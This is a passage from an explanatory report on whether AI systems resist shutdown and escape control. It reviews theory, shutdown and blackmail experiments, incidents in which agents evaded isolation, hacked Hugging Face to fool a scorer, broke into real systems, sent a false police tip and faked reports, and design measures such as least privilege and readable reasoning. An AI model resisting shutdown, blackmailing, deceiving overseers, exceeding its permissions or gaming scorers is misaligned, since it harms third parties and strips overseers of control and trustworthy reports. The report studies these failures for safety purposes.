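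The remaining theorem concerns patience. A useful agent should be willing to give up discovering 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow. If such an agent also sees no difference between shutting down at the start of tomorrow and running through tomorrow without discovering anything, it will give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering those 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown.

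Developers could try to train an agent not to tamper with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident of the result. An agent trained not to block the button could still try to avoid shutdown with a misleading argument, a decoy button or copies of itself that ignore the button. It might have learned to avoid only the methods that came up in training. Even a general aversion to tampering might fail if the agent later had a chance to achieve far more than it could in training.

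Thornley proposes dropping a condition called Completeness, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often violate it. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music may still be undecided after the law firm adds $100 to its offer, but if they had been exactly indifferent, the $100 would have settled it. An agent could similarly have neither a preference nor exact indifference between any short run and any long run, regardless of how many facts each contained, while still preferring more facts to fewer in runs of equal length. It would then be useful but would have no preference that gave it a reason to sacrifice anything to hasten or delay its shutdown.

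This approach is promising because it removes the motive for tampering without making the agent careless about its work. But a gap in preferences doesn't determine how the agent will choose between gambles on different run lengths, so the approach needs a further rule for such choices. Developers would also have to create the gaps through training and make sure that later training did not close them. Thornley examined the theorems' conditions and found none that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate in a way that kept it easy to shut down.

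### What if a machine's desires were random?

Gallow examines instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. Gallow gives each way the world could turn out a random score for how much Sia desires it. The scores are independent and have the same average. In any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either one, even if only one of them would keep Sia alive or give it more resources.

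In more complicated decisions, Sia tends to be biased towards acts with more predictable results, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that leave it more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes and Sia is equally likely to want any of them most, it has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day.

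Sia tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two outcomes, or adopt new desires that will lead it to one particular outcome. Each of the three possible results is equally likely to be the one Sia now likes best, and two of them involve keeping its desires, so the chance that it keeps them is two in three.

Gallow considers these biases too weak to make catastrophe the default result of building a superintelligence. The bias towards having more choices also doesn't always favour survival. Suppose Sia can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. The bias favours roulette because the safe option ends the game.

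However, the biases that remain matter most for correction. A shutdown ends the agent's choices, as taking the first prize does, and retraining changes its desires. Gallow accepts that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change what it wants. The objection therefore works better against the idea that machines will hoard resources than against the idea that they will resist correction. Gallow also gives the example of an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Such an agent has no use for advanced technology, but it can't deliver the milk if someone switches it off first.

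Critics have also objected to the assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent, since an agent that values a world with 1,000 paperclips will probably value one with 1,001. In an online discussion, Gallow asked what distribution of desires the critics would use instead. Gallow also pointed out that plans with more choices tend to be less predictable, so two of the biases conflict, and it is hard to know which is stronger.

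The desires developers are likely to produce are a better guide to whether a system will resist shutdown than desires picked at random. Developers want agents that finish long jobs, and such a goal favours staying on until the job is done much more consistently than a random desire would. They also want agents that stop when told to, and can train for that as well.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge even the bias towards preserving desires. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because it only requires the agent to take the means to goals it has, and an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it. They may be right about what rationality requires, but their argument matters less for predicting what a system will do. A system that compares possible futures by its current goal will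 still give a low score to a future in which people have retrained it to do something else.

### What if it maximises nothing?

Most of these arguments describe an agent that has stable preferences and picks the best available action. Thorstad notes that artificial agents may not work this way. A language model's behaviour can change with the wording of a request, and nobody has found a single quantity that such a model maximises.

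Even agents with goals usually have several, which limit one another. Thorstad tested this by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would infect all living people with tumours to speed up research, the model answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives. Thorstad also observes that many examples of systems learning the wrong goal come from very simple programs, and that a system trained on most of human knowledge is less likely to make such crude mistakes.

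GPT-4o's answer shows that the model could recognise what people find acceptable. It is weaker evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task with real tools, since the models that cheated on METR's tests could presumably also have explained why cheating was wrong. Experiments in which a model's task conflicts with a shutdown order are more informative.

Thornley's theorem linking preferences to tampering applies to any agent that thinks a step ahead and has reasonably consistent preferences about the outcomes in question. The agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility or be able to compare every pair of outcomes. The theorem wouldn't apply to a model whose preferences shifted with every prompt, but such a model would also be hard to trust with a week's work. Companies that sell agents for long jobs therefore have a commercial reason to train this inconsistency away.

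An agent can be consistent within a job without caring about anything beyond it. If its only goal is to finish today's work, it has some reason to avoid an interruption this afternoon but none to prevent its developer from replacing it next week. Developers can also limit the problem by making stopping on request part of every job, though they would then face Thornley's worry that the lesson might not carry over to situations unlike those in training.

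## What have AI systems actually done, and how strong is the evidence?

Researchers test how AI models respond to shutdown by giving them a task and then telling them to stop, or by letting them discover a plan to replace them. These experiments let researchers change one condition at a time, but the settings may not resemble real use. Since July 2026, AI companies have also disclosed incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' computers or misused real websites. These incidents had real victims, but they were not controlled experiments, and outsiders see only what the companies release.

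### Telling a model to stop

In the best-known shutdown experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the law and governance of interrupting AI agents, reports more than 100,000 trials in total.

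*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with its task still left its rate at 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when Grok 4 was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

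Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed an explicit instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. This may be why *The Law of Stop* reports shutdown resistance rates of up to 97% even with such an instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with three leading models, and resistance disappeared when they told the models that complying only meant continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down so that someone could wipe them and install a more capable system. A drive to survive or to finish the task wouldn't explain that result, since a wiped model can do neither. A likelier explanation is that the original message didn't make clear what the models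 were supposed to do. This fits GPT-5 and o3 well, but fits Grok 4 less well, since it often carried on after quite clear instructions.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and removed another source of doubt. A real agent that reads "stop now" can't always tell whether the message came from its operator or an attacker, so the researchers let the model verify the sender by checking a digital signature. They cut off recordings of agents at work, added a request to stop and recorded what the model did next. The 63,000 tests combined seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten stopping points.

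Models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. For comparison, the researchers ran a smaller number of tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a fake stop request in data the agent read. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
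|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, Claude Fable 5 looks far more resistant to shutdown than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini also stopped for most of the fake requests, so almost anyone who could add text to its input could have halted its work. Some of what earlier experiments counted as resistance may therefore have been reasonable caution.

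Caution doesn't explain every failure to stop, however. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. These cases made up just under 1% of all tests on those sessions. Models often mentioned unfinished work. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it hadn't submitted a completed fix. On the programming and command-line tasks, most models that failed to stop issued another command without openly refusing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed these failures.

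These results suggest that current models nearly always stop when it is clear who is asking, and that the exceptions mostly involve attachment to the task. The tests measured only how models responded to a request to stop, so they don't show whether a model would sabotage an off switch that worked without its cooperation.

### Threatening to replace a model

The best-known experiment on harmful choices first tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company. The model had access to e-mails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who published the study with Anthropic in 2025, tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios.

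*The Law of Stop* reports that leading models chose blackmail in 79% to 96% of runs. In a deliberately extreme version of the test, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life. According to The Jerusalem Post, models were most likely to misbehave when they faced replacement or a conflict between their assigned goals, and they frequently disobeyed explicit instructions. Lynch and colleagues found that instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

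Uuk and colleagues point out that the scenarios behind these rates made harmful action the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the tests may have measured problem-solving more than self-preservation. Some models also justified their actions as serving the company's interests. An AI office assistant with other options, such as asking a colleague for help, might behave quite differently.

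Critics usually worry that artificial settings make models look more dangerous than they are, but these settings can also make models look safer. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This comparison relies on the model's written reasoning, which isn't a perfect record of what produced its choices.

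Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's later view that the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic also reported that its newer models no longer behaved this way. If its explanation is right, the experiment is weaker evidence for the argument from instrumental goals, because the models may have been imitating familiar stories. Such a threat could still harm a real executive, whatever caused the model to make it.

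Removing blackmail does not remove related behaviour. In a follow-up to the original study, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human go-between. In some of these cases, the model acted against its user's instructions for a purpose of its own, such as protecting another model. *The Law of Stop* describes a separate case study in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and then denied it.

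### Lessons from ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised the methods used to study AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a system's makers do not want. They compared the field to 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. Researchers had published striking stories of apes combining signs in apparently meaningful ways, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied films of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, he concluded that Nim was largely copying his teachers.

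Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in research on scheming. They thought it relied too heavily on anecdotes, attributed human traits to machines too readily, included too few studies with proper control conditions, and lacked a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They recommended better experiments, but did not argue that AI systems cannot scheme.

The criticism applies best to the blackmail study, which most people know as a single dramatic story, and less to the shutdown experiments, which varied the instructions and measured the effect. In the DeepMind result, one added sentence changed the most natural reading of the original finding, which shows why controls matter. Biyani and colleagues included such comparisons from the start. They treated the reasons models gave as labels for the models' text and did not claim to know the models' motives.

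### Grading the studies

Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers independently rated each study's construct validity (whether it measures what it claims to measure), content validity (whether it covers all the important aspects of what it measures), and external validity (whether its findings carry over to other settings, including real use). They settled disagreements by majority vote.

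Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 ratings in all.

| Property | Ratings for | Ratings against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
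| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

The reviewers rated the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. None of the studies they reviewed had high external validity. They chose studies partly for how influential they were, which probably favoured dramatic positive results, yet the evidence was still only weak.

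Strategic deception and goal misgeneralisation get the same verdict despite a large difference in evidence. Six ratings support strategic deception, while only one supports goal misgeneralisation, and it comes from a study that Uuk and colleagues doubt was measuring misgeneralisation at all. The verdicts match because the rules require only one study of moderate quality if nothing contradicts it.

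The verdicts also cover systems available only up to mid-2025. The one on situational awareness is probably the most outdated, since Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use. It was reasonable for the models of the time, because the evidence against situational awareness included the best-rated study in the review.

Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties with high external validity. For example, they would not let hundreds of agents attack a real company to find out whether the agents would do it, although OpenAI accidentally let this happen in July 2026.

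### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

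*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents got around this isolation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They bypassed its safeguards and reached private data. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

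The dates below come from Wijk and colleagues and from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4–7 | Heavy activity by agents causes an outage at OpenAI. The company investigates, wipes the messages agents have left on an internal system and restarts testing |
| 8 | Agents begin exchanging messages again |
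| 11 | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
| 12 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment for unknown reasons |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
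| 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time during the attack, but it didn't know the attack was happening. This is the same lack of feedback that Wiener illustrated with ataxia. OpenAI had also had a warning, as Knight Capital did. It repaired the system involved in the outage, but within about a day of the restart, agents were using the replacement to communicate. Forlini reports that OpenAI admitted some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

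The agents were trying to cheat. Within hours of finding one another, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for not using the specified flaw. Most of those who attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed.

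Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One decided not to take part. Another avoided changing or deleting Hugging Face's systems but kept using stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues concluded that such doubts very rarely limited what agents did.

The incident gives mixed support to the argument from instrumental goals. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. The broader interest looks like acquiring resources in case they prove useful. But the agents showed little sign of self-preservation. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results might help the others. When Hugging Face revoked their access,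 some of the remaining agents only noted this and waited.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. Forlini reports that OpenAI found 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among the hardest 22%. The incident had no control group, but this comparison is close to one. It suggests that agents had much less reason to take part when they could do their tasks.

### How far can outsiders trust the account?

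OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke to staff, and obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some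 of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

A more serious weakness is that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, because people could not read so much material in six days. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers did not catch it lying but could not rule this out. The figures on agents' motives are therefore approximate. The basic facts are better supported, because Hugging Face published its own account with evidence from its own systems.

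### Incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic found that its models had also broken into real systems. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, all in hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

Claude might therefore have attacked real systems only because it believed they were fake. To check this, Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, and gave it back to Claude Mythos 5. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. This test usefully combines the two kinds of evidence, because it started from a real event and changed only one thing. Anthropic also reports, reassuringly, that Claude never tried to hide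 its actions or work with other agents, that it stayed focused on its exercise, and that in some cases it tried to stop the task.

Finding the incidents was difficult. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in July. In August, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, but found no other case as serious.

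In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they were better trained or recognised the test. Until researchers can tell which explanation is right, a good test result will be hard to interpret.

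On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model came to a page about the murder and filled in the police department's tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude claimed to recall seeing someone who matched "the description in the area", although the page contained no description.

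Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms. The model did something its instructions had failed to rule out, so the incident resembles the CoastRunners boat more than the attack on Hugging Face. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

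Bot Mutiny adds that the same disclosure covered Claude models that exploited flaws in outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach paywalled data. These actions are harder to excuse as the result of gaps in the instructions. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

### How serious were these events?

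Every real incident here is a deviation on the scale used by Stix and colleagues. Bounded loss of control begins at a cost of $1.4 billion on that scale, and nothing published about these incidents suggests a cost near that.

| Event | What was real | What was artificial | Degree of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown experiments | In one set, recordings of developers' work | The stop requests | None outside the test |
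| Blackmail experiments | Nothing | The company, the e-mails and the threat | None outside the test |
| Attack on Hugging Face | The victim and the stolen credentials | The hacking tasks, many of them impossible | Deviation, but a serious one |
| Claude's four break-ins | The victims | The exercise, and the claim that there was no internet | Deviation |
| False murder tip | The website and the police | The made-up task | Deviation |

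The scale does not separate these events well. A false tip that a spam filter caught counts as a deviation, and so does a break-in by 700 agents that their maker, OpenAI, failed to notice for more than a week. The two events differ in who was able to end them. Hugging Face's staff cut off the agents, after many had stopped for reasons nobody has explained. The harm an incident caused is a poor measure of how close it came to being worse. If the agents had chosen a less capable victim, or had kept running, OpenAI might have learned of the attack much later.

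The incidents weaken the objection that the evidence comes only from artificial settings, because they show that agents sometimes harm real organisations. In the Hugging Face case, the agents did so after writing that they should not. No one had scripted that attack or given the agents a choice between two bad options.

All the incidents happened during tests by developers or their partners, and the worst happened where companies had asked the AI to hack and had removed the usual filters. Anthropic therefore considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The least alarming incident, the false tip, came from a much more ordinary activity, browsing the web.

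This offers limited comfort, because developers' internal work is itself a real setting, with some of the most capable models and often the weakest restrictions. The known cases are also only those that someone found. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These incidents can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many agents had both the opportunity and a motive to misbehave. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

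### Low risk, for now

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic concluded that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably contain most of what remained. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise that they were being tested more often than the company believed.

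In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, on behalf of METR, that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

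The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. An unfavourable judgement published under these terms is probably sincere. The favourable judgement is harder to assess because the reviewers had no independent access to the models or the data.

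Reassurance based on AI systems' limited capabilities quickly goes out of date. METR's latest estimate is that the length of task agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, agents in early December could finish tasks about two and a half times as long as agents in mid-July could. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much more access to Anthropic's data, again found that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

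## Which design choices help, and can control be guaranteed?

Designers can restrict a system from outside, whatever its abilities and motives, rather than relying only on its limited abilities to keep it under control. Stix and colleagues recommend starting with such restrictions because researchers don't agree on which abilities, or how much of each, an AI system would need to escape control. Outside restrictions also help when a system malfunctions. When users asked some early OpenAI models about one very rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead, an error that better goals would not have prevented.

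### What can the system reach?

An AI system's deployment context is what its owner uses it for, and where. An army that uses a model to transcribe old documents takes a much smaller risk than one that uses the same model to choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a failure there would probably cause severe harm, and complexity or lack of time would let the failure spread before anyone could respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits or safeguards.

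Affordances are the means a system has to affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the authorisations to use them. For example, an agent may be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read it. The difference matters when an agent misbehaves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials to get past its permissions, but an agent with no network connection could not use such credentials.

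A written instruction is weaker than either. Anthropic's instructions to Claude Haiku 4.5 did not prevent the false tip to the police. A browser that could load pages but not submit forms would have prevented it, even though nobody had thought of tip forms.

Least privilege is a long-standing rule in computer security that a program should have only the access its task needs. Suppose a company uses an agent to compare suppliers' invoices with the original orders and draft an e-mail to the supplier when they differ. The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent an employee's login. The table shows what changes if the company instead grants only the access the job needs.

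| Access with an employee's login | Access the job needs | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Read, send and delete e-mail | Read the invoice mailbox and save drafts | Send or delete anything, or read other mail |
| Open and edit shared files | Read the folder of orders | Alter an order to match a false invoice, or read staff records |
| Approve payments | None | Pay anyone |
| Browse the web and run any program | Run one comparison program, with no network connection | Upload files, fill in forms or install software |
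| Create accounts and change passwords | None | Give itself more access |
| Stay logged in | Access that expires after each day's batch | Carry on when nobody expects it to be working |

Someone now has to send the messages, which at 40 a day and 30 seconds each takes 20 minutes a day, or about 80 hours a year. The agent can still overlook a false invoice or write a misleading draft, and a fraudster could hide instructions for the agent in an invoice. But the agent can only cause harm through a draft or report that a person will read.

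Because of those 80 hours, people will keep being tempted to let the agent send its own mail. Stix and colleagues expect that economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give agents this kind of wider access. They also warn that much more capable systems might persuade people to grant more access, or find a way around the restrictions, so they expect these measures to work best now and in the near future.

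All these restrictions depend on whoever runs the system. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer enforce the restrictions, because anyone can run a copy with any tools and retrain it to remove its refusals. Before publishing, the developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning that material as methods applied after training did. Filtering removes knowledge but does not prevent a model from having a bad goal.

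Publishing weights also has benefits, since outsiders can study the model and no single company controls access to it. A developer that is unsure whether to publish can offer the model as an online service first, because it can still release the weights later but can't take them back once they are published.

### Slowing, stopping and undoing

A speed limit slows the build-up of harm without requiring anyone to understand what has gone wrong. If the invoice agent could send its own mail, limited to ten messages an hour, and a clerk checked the sent folder every two hours, a fault could produce about 20 bad messages before the clerk saw them. The limit has to cover all copies of the agent together, because a hundred copies could otherwise send a thousand messages an hour. A speed limit also delays legitimate work at busy times, such as the end of the month.

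An automatic halt stops the system when a measurement crosses a set threshold. The five-second halt in the Flash Crash worked well, but the trading firms' own pauses and Waymo's stationary taxis made matters worse. A halt is useful only if the system can stop in a safe state. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between databases might leave some of them in neither. Programmers have long avoided this problem by dividing the job into steps that either finish completely or leave everything as it was.

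Designers can also make actions reversible. For example, an agent can work on a copy of a file, its outgoing mail can be held for half an hour, and a deleted database can stay recoverable for a month. This need not slow the agent much if few of its actions affect anything outside its own work. In the 98-action run described earlier, a half-hour delay on outgoing mail would have left time to catch the misdirected message. Backups must be out of the agent's reach, or the same mistake could destroy both the original and the backup. Keeping deleted data also takes up storage and may conflict with a customer's wish to have it erased. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a trade secret to a competitor, who will still know it after the message is recalled.

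### Learning from interruptions

A stop button is less useful if a system learns to avoid situations where people press it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), using the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, but when it rains, someone has to switch the robot off and carry it in.

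Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a day of fetching boxes outside, 6 for a day of sorting inside, and 0 for a day when it is interrupted. If it rains on half of all days and the robot is interrupted whenever it goes out in the rain, going outside earns an average of 5 points. Because of the interruptions, the robot may learn to stay inside, even though its owner wanted it to fetch boxes whenever the weather allowed.

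Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Sarsa bases the value of going outside on what the robot actually did next, including when it was switched off, so it arrives at 5. Q-learning uses the best thing the robot could have done next, so it arrives at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, as long as interruptions leave the system enough chances to explore. They also proved that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

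A drawback of this result is that the robot learns nothing from being stopped, whereas in the off-switch game it defers because a person's decision to stop it is informative. The proof also concerns habits that a system picks up from reward. A system that can foresee a shutdown and plan around it would still have a motive to do so, a problem that corrigibility research addresses. Developers commonly train language models with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from what actually followed, so they need to ensure that runs cut short by a person don't count as failures.

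### Reasoning that people can read

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which lets people see a bad plan before the agent carries it out. The reasoning also helps people investigate afterwards. Without it, investigators of the attack on Hugging Face would have had a much harder time working out that the agents were trying to fool a scorer.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then often chose "A" wrongly, and justified the choice with arguments that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training for writing about its plans to cheat. The model learned to hide those plans and still cheated often.

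Developers who want readable reasoning therefore have to leave it uncorrected, even when it reveals unwanted behaviour, and change the behaviour by some other means. They may also have to give up designs that reason in strings of numbers, even if those designs are cheaper or more capable.

### Could a capable system just answer questions?

A more radical choice is to build a system that doesn't pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent can be dangerous only if it combines intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no goals and could only state probabilities.

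The system would have two parts. A world model would propose theories that explain the available data and weight each by how likely it is to be true. An inference machine would then use all the theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Companies could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the probability of harm is too high.

Suppose an agent wants to restart a hospital's server. Under the best theory, which has a 90% chance of being right, the risk to patients is 0.1%. Under a rival theory, which has a 10% chance of being right, the risk is 30%. Weighting each estimate by its theory's probability gives a risk of about 3.1%. If the hospital accepts at most 1%, the guardrail blocks the restart, whereas a system that relied on the best theory alone would allow it.

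Several features should keep the system from developing goals. Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so the system isn't free to choose an answer for its effect on people. Its training separates whether a statement is true from whether someone would say it. People can also ask it to predict a world in which it doesn't exist, so that it can't make a prediction come true by announcing it.

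In practice the system could only approximate the correct probabilities, and nobody has yet shown that the full design works. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to improve these approximations. In the short term, they plan to build a guardrail by retraining an existing model, which would offer weaker assurances. They also think a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, which would make it expensive.

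Users could turn such a system into an agent by asking it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, having a simple program carry out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but they accept that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

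History supports the objection. A language model that only predicts text has no goal of its own, but developers quickly wrapped such models in programs that act. The demand that Branwen predicted for systems that act would also apply to a Scientist AI. Still, the design would change how people lose control. Someone would have to build the program that lets the model act, and could later dismantle it, whereas an agent with a hidden goal may work against its owner without anyone having chosen that. This advantage lasts only while the developer keeps the weights secure, because a thief could remove the guardrail.

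### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly split work among several agents, and a model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

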